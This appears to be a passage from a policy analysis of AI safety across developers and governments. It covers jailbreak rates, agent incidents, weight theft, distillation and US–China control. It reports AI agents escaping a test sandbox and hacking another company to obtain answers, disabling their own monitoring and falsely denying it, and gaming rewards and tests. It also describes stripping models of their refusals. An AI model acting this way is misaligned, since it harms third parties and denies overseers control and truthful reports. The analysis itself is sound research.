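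In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. This time the testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure ability, so the results don't show how much safer those models would have been with their filters on.

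Among leading companies that keep their weights private, the differences are smaller. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%. An attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt were independent, 50 attempts to get help with chemical weapons would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and about a 95% chance against Neon. The real chance is lower if the company notices the first few attempts and closes the account.

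A developer's nationality isn't a reliable guide here either. Fakti.bg reports that in Gray Swan's tests of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the highest rate, 94.3%, was for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, made by the American company Nvidia.

### How the companies conduct themselves

A developer's safety depends on how its models behave, but also on whether the company looks for dangers before a release, lets outsiders check its work, and has someone with the authority to stop it.

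The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on safety. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. For the summer edition, seven outside experts considered 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026, and gave grades from A down to F. The table shows the overall grades and three of the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
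|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The companies' grades for safety frameworks, their published rules for dealing with dangerous abilities in their models, range from B- to F. On existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, no company got better than D+, and the experts called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". Of the six areas, the companies differ least on existential safety, which is also the area premise one is mainly about.

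In Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, Shakeel Hashim writes that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones. The index's averages support this. The five American companies, counting Google DeepMind as American, average 1.78 on a scale where a C is worth 2, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI, and the lowest score went to Mistral, which is French.

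The grades also don't predict very well how models behave. Meta got a D+, yet its model cheated less on CheatBench than any other company's model except Claude Opus 5.5. Google DeepMind got a C, but Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked near the bottom. One reason may be that ten of the index's 37 indicators are about sharing information, which a company can do well even if its model cheats.

Amodei's strongest argument against premise one was that developers differ in their willingness to hold a model back. The index suggests this difference has been shrinking. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds, and some now make the promise conditional on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic restore its commitment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on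 the panel, said companies had gone from promising to release systems only with adequate safety measures to planning to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

They have also become more alike in what they will do for armed forces. The same four companies once banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed those bans and began seeking defense work. Anthropic still restricts the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and these restrictions matter for the risk of domination.

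Outsiders who have looked more closely at Anthropic, the top company in the index, haven't found its safety case very reassuring. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. In a later review, METR added that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast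 AI progress was speeding up inside the company.

If Anthropic's models are safe mostly because they can't yet do much damage, then any other company's models of similar ability are safe for the same reason, and Anthropic's are less of an exception than the company's grade suggests.

The labs' cultures may still differ in ways the grades don't capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thinks Anthropic's technical staff understand the dangers better than people at other labs, though still not nearly well enough, and that OpenAI's problems run deeper. He wrote this after David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said the companies weren't being nearly careful enough. These are impressions, but Mowshowitz talks to people at several labs, and Robinson worked at one of them.

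### When agents got loose

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could turn software flaws into working attacks. It had weakened the models' refusals so that they wouldn't hide this ability. The test environment was meant to be isolated except for a connection to a server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's account in ITPro's *An "unprecedented cyber incident"*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the package software, used it to move through OpenAI's research systems, and got onto the internet. They identified Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, as a possible source of the test answers, and broke into its production database using stolen credentials and more unknown flaws.

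OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but only inside the test. The models broke into another company on their own initiative to get the answers and score well, so this was misalignment of the same kind that CheatBench measures. Transformer quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who wrote afterward that "it is very easy to misalign and underconstrain powerful models".

The incident also showed that strict safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company turned to GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that had done worse than its American rivals in CAISI's safeguard tests a few weeks earlier.

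This was not OpenAI's only accident. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Later in October, OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied it, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

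Anthropic has had similar problems. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

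Even UK AISI, a government institute that exists to make AI safer, had an incident. On July 28, it discovered data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

Ranking companies by the number of these cases would be a mistake. OpenAI's total of 19 partly reflects how much it has chosen to publish, and a company that never looked for such incidents would report none. OpenAI's cases seem more serious than Anthropic's, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's database. But people who worry about AI safety run the tests at all three organizations, and their good intentions didn't keep the agents contained.

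### The model OpenAI held back

Two months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring out in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal said the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. In November, OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

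This is good evidence against the strong form of premise one. A developer disliked its test results and changed what it released to the public. A company without those tests, or with lower standards, might have released the model. Amodei says a careful developer should act this way, and many people consider this developer less careful than his company. Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale. Phan and colleagues report that it rolled back a training run after its agents learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

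But the delay lasted only weeks, and we don't know whether OpenAI would accept one lasting years. Keeping a model from customers also doesn't protect anybody from what it does inside the company. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

### What carries over to later models

Developers differ greatly in how easily their models can be misused. The differences depend on things a developer controls: whether it publishes the weights, how well it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and whether it monitors for attackers. These will still matter as models improve, because a more capable model lets a determined user do more harm.

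For misalignment, measured differences in everyday cheating are also large but much less stable. Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash did badly in autumn 2026. By November, Google had Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6%. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in about half a year and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The rankings might change again before superintelligence is built, so they are a weak basis for choosing who could hold it safely.

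More capable models may also be harder to keep honest. In an experiment cited by NIST, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic rewrote common tests so that no honest solution existed, and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Phan and colleagues likewise found that older models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than recent ones, even after finding an opportunity to cheat. The very low cheating rates for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that developers can reverse this trend, at least for the kinds of cheating they know how to look for.

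OpenAI may have found a way to train the habit out, or the model may have learned which behavior gets caught. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model "cheats"* that training can teach models to evade the monitors watching them, a problem he described as mainly theoretical until recently. Agents in CheatBench that suspected a test of their honesty didn't cheat any less, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the second explanation. But this finding covers only agents that voiced their suspicions, and others may have suspected a test without saying so.

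## What becomes of a model's safeguards when someone else gets it?

The same model can be fairly safe with one holder and dangerous with another, because most of its safeguards are outside the weights.

Anthropic uses this in its own products. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anybody can use Fable, which has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser ones, and organizations have to apply to use it.

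Fable blocks requests to break into systems, even to test their defenses, and requests for code that exploits software flaws. It also blocks most biology research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that an older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos found 89.6% of 1,829 publicly known software flaws. Fable's customers can't use that ability, though the model they are using has it.

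A thief who copied the weights would have everything Mythos can do, without even the looser filters, whichever of the two products the weights had been running.

### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Of the six main safeguards, only trained refusals travel with the weights. Filters, monitoring, account rules, updates and shut-off all stay with the developer.

Filters are programs separate from the model. Anthropic's, which it calls classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the filters on an earlier version, Fable 5, to block many requests that were probably harmless. A small trick might then get some of those requests through, but not the really dangerous ones. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filters. A government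 that stole a model and offered it to its own public would probably add filters, but it would choose what they blocked.

Monitoring catches attacks that a filter misses, because a series of requests can add up to an attack even if each one looks innocent. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to look for such patterns, though some business customers are exempt for now. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) says that over six months the company found and disrupted hacking operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and people with political motives. It could do this because the hackers were sending their requests to Anthropic, which would not have seen them if the hackers had run the model on their own machines.

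Account rules determine who can be a customer. For example, Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and checks organizations before giving them Mythos. These rules don't restrict people who already have a copy of a model, because they can run it without an account.

Anthropic used both updates and shut-off in June 2026. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of this, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. It then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable came back on July 1. Mythos returned at first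 only for a set of American organizations that the government had approved.

The shut-off may have been an overreaction. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company has an interest in saying so, but the government lifted its controls on Fable. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with the company on the model.

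The shut-off worked, whether or not it was needed. Anthropic withdrew a model from all its customers three days after releasing it, then restored access with a better filter. If it had published the weights on June 9, by June 12 people would have had copies that no government order could switch off, and the new filter would have protected only those who chose to install it.

Some people obtain a model's capabilities without taking its weights, either by distilling the model or by buying access from an illicit reseller who opens accounts under false names. The table shows which of the original developer's safeguards still work in each case.

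| Safeguard | Customer of an illicit reseller | Holder of copied weights | Holder of a distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Until the holder removes them | Only as far as the training copies them |
| Filters | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring | Partly, since the reseller mixes many people's requests | No | No |
| Account rules | Evaded | No | No |
| Updates | Yes | No | No |
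| Shut-off | Yes, if the developer finds the account | No | No |

For misuse, then, premise one fails even when two holders have exactly the same weights.

### How long trained refusals last

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests mostly in the later stages of training, after it has learned dangerous facts and skills. Further training can remove the refusals and leave that knowledge in place, for far less than the model originally cost.

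Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to stop refusing requests, and then to be as good as possible at biology and hacking tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training removed almost all refusals. The altered model still did worse on the dangerous tasks than o3, a model whose weights OpenAI kept private and which it had not put in its high-risk category for either field.

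That result helped OpenAI decide to publish. The company was relying on the model's limited abilities, since it had just shown that the refusals wouldn't last. Nobody could make that argument for publishing a model like Mythos, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Some researchers have tried to train refusals that survive tampering. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested several of these attempts in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat protections that had looked strong. They warned that even measuring durability is very hard, because a defense that stops the attacks its inventors thought of may fail against others.

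A more promising approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several small models from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with earlier protections, and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

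This protection stays with the weights, because a thief can't recover knowledge that the model doesn't contain. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. The method also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can leave out a narrow part of biology without much loss, but leaving out everything about software flaws would make a model bad at programming.

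Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for a different reason. During training, it limited how much they improved at certain kinds of AI research, such as designing better language models, so that they wouldn't speed up AI development as much. According to Help Net Security, the company says both models are roughly level with the weaker Opus 5.5 in those areas and that related skills such as coding didn't suffer. Someone who stole either model would get it with the same limits, though a thief with enough chips could try to train it past them.

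The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise warns that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily, and that the developer can't recall the model. Often people don't need to remove anything. For example, GLM-5.2, as Z.ai published it, never refused CAISI's long hacking tasks.

The risk of misalignment changes less when someone copies a model. The copy has the same weights, so it has the same goals and hidden faults, and premise one is close to true on the day of the theft. The developer may later correct a fault that remains in the thief's copy.

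The thief may also make the model behave worse in other ways while trying to remove its refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then began to give malicious advice and praise the idea of AI enslaving humans in conversations unrelated to code. On questions chosen to elicit such answers, it gave them about 20% of the time. Not every way of removing refusals will have this effect, but someone who trains a model to help with crime could also make it less safe for themselves.

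### Distillation

Anyone who can ask a model questions, whether with permission or under a false name, can distil it, while stealing its weights requires access to a closely guarded file.

Researchers at Google developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, to transfer what a large model had learned to a smaller, cheaper one. Suppose the large model, or *teacher*, gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a dog, 9% of being a wolf and 1% of being a cat. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the small model, or *student*, until its percentages come close to the teacher's. The student learns more from these percentages than from the label "dog" alone, because it also learns that this dog looks a bit like a wolf.

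Someone who copies a chatbot from outside usually sees only the text it writes, so the process is simpler:

1. Write a large number of questions or tasks in the area to be copied, such as programming.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, along with its reasoning if possible.
3. Throw out the bad answers.
4. Train the student to produce the remaining ones.

The teacher can also mark the student's work. The student then practices with reinforcement learning, and the teacher's marks are the reward.

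Most distillation is legitimate. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research center at Georgetown University, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google distils its larger Gemini models into small Flash ones. She adds that academics often distil companies' models, and that people mostly accept this as long as the academics aren't building a competitor.

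In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's outputs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---:|---|
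| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe answers |

That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the accounts were hard to spot one at a time. The companies got the accounts through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Huge numbers of very similar prompts, all aimed at the same few skills, revealed the copying. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

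Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Anthropic competes with all of them and campaigns for export controls, so it gains from the accusation. But OpenAI and Google also reported that Chinese companies were distilling their models, and Toner thinks there is strong evidence of this.

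How much the companies gained is less clear. Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Toner told the senators that distillation is probably not the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She pointed out that their talented researchers make real discoveries, and that distillation lets a developer skip or speed up only some stages of training. Her account is more convincing, because Anthropic counted exchanges, and that count doesn't measure how much the student models improved.

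A distiller also gets less than a thief, who has all the finished model's abilities at once. The distiller gets better training data for a model that may still be worse than the original.

Developers can fight distillation without cutting off their customers. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99%. Distillers had sometimes tried to extract Claude's reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation, which Anthropic now prevents for all customers who connect their own software to Claude. A reduction of that size would have left the earlier campaigns with between 160,000 and 1.6 million exchanges. Even the lower figure is about as many as DeepSeek made in total, which DeepSeek presumably found worthwhile.

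### Whether safe behavior gets copied too

Anthropic's main safety argument against distillation is that it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. The company says distilled models are "unlikely to retain" those safeguards, but its February report includes no measurements.

Anthropic is plainly right that filters, monitoring and the other safeguards on the developer's side don't carry over to a distilled model, since none of them is in the answers it trains on. Refusals are a harder case because they are in the answers. If a distiller asked Claude for help with a thousand crimes and trained a student model on the replies, the student would learn to refuse. But distillers choose the questions, and the three Chinese companies mostly asked about coding, tools and reasoning, where Claude seldom has a reason to refuse. They could also delete any refusals they collected.

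There is some direct evidence that distillation can make a model less safe. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested an existing open-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its own R1, and found that it behaved less safely than the original. R1 had weak safeguards itself, so this result doesn't show what would happen with outputs from a model with stronger ones.

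A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They trained another copy of the original model on those numbers, and it came to like owls too. A tendency to misbehave spread in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had started out as different models. If a Chinese company trained its own model on Claude's answers, that model would therefore be unlikely to pick up Claude's character in this way.

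A developer that distills another company's model can give its own model whatever character it chooses to train. DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarian rule. Anthropic thinks this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer people away from such subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using an American model to build a safeguard that protects the Chinese government. Anthropic's claim that distillation strips out protections is therefore a little too simple, because the new developer can add its own, and these may be worse for the public or meant to protect somebody else.

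### What attackers are using now

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The attackers were using programs that direct AI agents to probe a target and break in, which security professionals had originally built to test their clients' defenses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that these programs were now widely available and that attackers paired them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which software sends requests to a model.)

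The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission. The security company Infrawatch has found programs of this kind running on 8,105 internet hosts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of those hosts may belong to legitimate testers.

Open models and resellers defeat safeguards in different ways. An attacker with an open model doesn't have to deal with its developer. One who goes through a reseller still sends requests to the developer, whose filters apply and who can close the account. Closing it may not help for long, because the reseller can open another. Anthropic says that in the networks it studied, a new account replaced each one it banned.

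The NCSC's finding is good evidence that people will misuse capable models once they can get them without supervision. It also counts against the view that a model's safeguards hardly matter because criminals could do the same things anyway. The agency said the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and badly configured systems, and that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. But the attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent, and organizations in several industries reported incidents.

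These attacks are much weaker evidence about stolen frontier models. The NCSC blamed models that developers had given away and access that resellers had bought, and it didn't mention stolen weights. Preventing theft from Anthropic or OpenAI would have done little to stop the attacks.

A stolen frontier model could do a different kind of damage. Help Net Security reports that at one security company, which Anthropic didn't name, every other frontier model tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos 5.2 found. Defenders who have Mythos can fix such flaws, but a thief could exploit them first, even if the victim had changed the default password.

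Few criminals could use the stolen weights directly. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, and running a model that large requires a lot of expensive hardware. Ordinary criminals would benefit mainly if the thief published the weights or rented out the model. They could then get it the way they get other open or illegally resold models, and it would have abilities that Anthropic now gives only to organizations it has checked.

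## Would American or Chinese control lead to different outcomes?

A government that takes charge of a model gets everything a thief would, plus the engineers who built it and the data centers it runs on. Most arguments about which government should have the most powerful AI compare the American and Chinese governments. Either might have to stop a system it was losing control of, or might have a system that did as it was told. People usually prefer the same government in both cases, but a government that would quickly shut down a disobedient AI could still do terrible things with an obedient one.

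### Which government would pull the plug

The best argument for trusting Beijing with a runaway AI assumes the worst about its motives. It draws on remarks by Victor Shih, a political scientist in San Diego who studies China's leaders, in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

In Shih's account, the Chinese Communist Party puts keeping its power ahead of nearly everything else. It will turn down a policy that would save lives or speed up growth if the policy would also make scientists more independent or loosen the party's hold on the banks. An AI controlled by nobody, or by a rival faction, would threaten the party's power far more than an independent scientist would. The party therefore wants to be able to stop everything if it has to, and Shih thinks it cares as much about developing that ability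 as about developing AI.

Shih's evidence includes a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science and technology. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said China had to invest in AI but couldn't go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih expects the party to put people in government agencies and companies whose job is to stop the AI if necessary. He is almost certain that DeepSeek's headquarters already has somebody who can pull the plug, because every major Chinese internet company has one. In America, he says, all but one or two companies are trying to reach AGI as soon as possible.

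This argument holds even if no one in Beijing cares about humanity, because a party that wanted only to stay in power would still not want a machine that took power away from it. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke likewise thinks Beijing's obsession with control is a reason to take its safety efforts seriously.

But officials can only stop a dangerous system if they notice it. When Patel asked what would make them shut down an AI, Shih gave the example of one producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could deal with it. Officials looking for forbidden content would catch that quickly. They might well miss the kind of system MIRI worries about, which would behave perfectly, and presumably repeat the party line, until it was strong enough to take over.

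Shutting down DeepSeek's systems also wouldn't stop the copies of its open-weight models that people around the world have downloaded. Chinese companies have published many of their best models this way, and allowing it seems inconsistent with a government that insists on safety controls. The companies have become a little more careful. Thorbecke reports that Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed, and that Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights in stages.

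The party has a strong reason to hurry, too. Shih says that President Xi Jinping personally cares a great deal about competition with the United States and wants to win. The party will spend heavily on AI and help DeepSeek find chips. A leader who feared both a runaway AI and an American victory would have to decide which was more likely, and might easily get it wrong.

### What the two governments have said and done

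Chinese regulators have been writing about loss of control since September 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A safety framework from that month said future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control a principle of policy. In May 2026, regulators told developers of AI agents to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behavior. In July, Xi said AI should "always remain under human control".

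The strongest warning appeared on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

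The warning, however, is only one sentence near the end of a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. 青原 then calls for firm red lines and for leaving industry room to experiment. 青原 also criticizes export controls but doesn't propose that anybody slow down. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

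Chinese companies aren't behaving as if they expect the government to stop them. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", a step toward the intelligence explosion that *Qiushi* warned about. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are starting to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. If that's right, they may not see much need to slow AI development.

In September 2026, both governments had to respond to the same warnings from America. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, said that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Amodei then called for the industry to slow down.

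President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Otago Daily Times' *'Very negative forces' raising concerns over AI*. ABP Live's *‘AI Could Kill Us...’* reports that when reporters asked whether AI itself worried him, he said his only concern was what would happen if America didn't win. He accepted that some regulation was necessary, but the Associated Press notes that he gave no details. Two days later, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). But The Straits Times reports that the state newspaper Global Times attacked Anthropic's call to slow down as a Cold War tactic.

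On paper, China has taken loss of control of AI more seriously than the American president has. But most of the Chinese evidence is speeches and guidelines, while the US government has caused Anthropic to shut off a frontier model, Fable 5. Although that case was about misuse and Anthropic cooperated, it shows that Washington can act very quickly against a model when it wants to.

The two governments have also moved a little closer together. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI shouldn't be autonomous in major military actions. Thorbecke calls this the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation, and neither government gave much detail.

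### Whether the bad news would reach the top

A leader won't stop a dangerous AI system without knowing that it is dangerous, and dictators are often the last to hear bad news. Shih describes how this could happen in China. Members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, used to debate as equals and sometimes overruled the party's leader. Xi has moved most decisions into smaller groups where nearly everyone ranks below him and nobody dares to disagree. He also purges officials who stall. An official who discovered that a favored AI project was going wrong might think it safer to say nothing.

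The rest of the world might not find out about reckless decisions or near-disasters. This comes up in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online discussion started by a citizen of neither country. ("CCP" is the Chinese Communist Party and "USG" the US government.) One participant argues that Chinese censorship would hide such events, as it hid information about the origins of COVID. Another replies that the leading labs publish little wherever they are, so they are equally opaque.

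That reply is partly true, since the Australian government didn't learn for months that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal. But the public eventually found out, and OpenAI published other failures itself. Coxon was able to leave Anthropic and warn the country on television. The participant who complained about censorship could have added that nearly all the lab workers who have resigned in protest were in the West.

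But free speech didn't make Trump believe the warnings. Shih thinks Xi may be better prepared than American leaders, because he spends about 270 days a year in policy meetings and asks experts unscripted questions. Shih is less sure how well Xi understands the details of technology.

China could probably stop a dangerous system faster once Xi was convinced, because he wouldn't have to persuade anyone else. America would be more likely to discover in time that a system needed to be stopped. It is hard to say which advantage would matter more in an emergency.

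This uncertainty weakens the safety case for favoring either government, because somebody who doesn't know which one is safer can't reduce the risk much by helping one of them win. It doesn't prove premise one, that the two governments would be equally safe.

### What each would do with an obedient system

It is much easier to tell the two governments apart if the AI does what they want.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists four tools that AI could give an autocracy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Swarms of autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Mass surveillance could find dissidents before they organized. AI could aim propaganda at each person for years. An AI strategy adviser, or "virtual Bismarck", could help the government outmaneuver its enemies at home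 and abroad.

Dictators now depend on large numbers of people to watch, arrest and fight for them, and those people can change sides. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with obedient machines, which is why Aschenbrenner feared that such a dictatorship could last more or less forever. It might also be strong enough to impose its rule on other countries.

There are good reasons to expect China's government to use such tools. Participants in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* point to its repression in Tibet and Hong Kong, and especially to the police state it has built to control the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. One of them considers this worse in scale and intensity than anything the United States has done to its own citizens. (Slavery would be a counterexample, but not a recent one.)

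Shih also sees a reason for concern in Xi's own history. Xi suffered terribly in the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao began in 1966. Some people of his generation concluded that the party was too dictatorial and that China should become freer. Shih thinks Xi learned instead to make sure he was on the winning side, because the winners can do terrible things to their enemies. The party's determination to hold power might lead it to stop a disobedient AI, but it also makes the party dangerous if it controls an AI that obeys.

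American control could be safer even if American leaders are no better as people than Chinese leaders, because American leaders answer to voters, courts and a free press. One participant in the online discussion thinks America would get a couple of chances to change direction before AI locks in the long-term future, whereas China might get none.

Like many people who doubt that anyone will control superintelligence, the person who started the discussion thinks the idea of a race is probably wrong. But they also ask why a foreigner should prefer an American AGI even if it can be controlled. They complain that Amodei, Altman and Aschenbrenner treat its superiority as an axiom.

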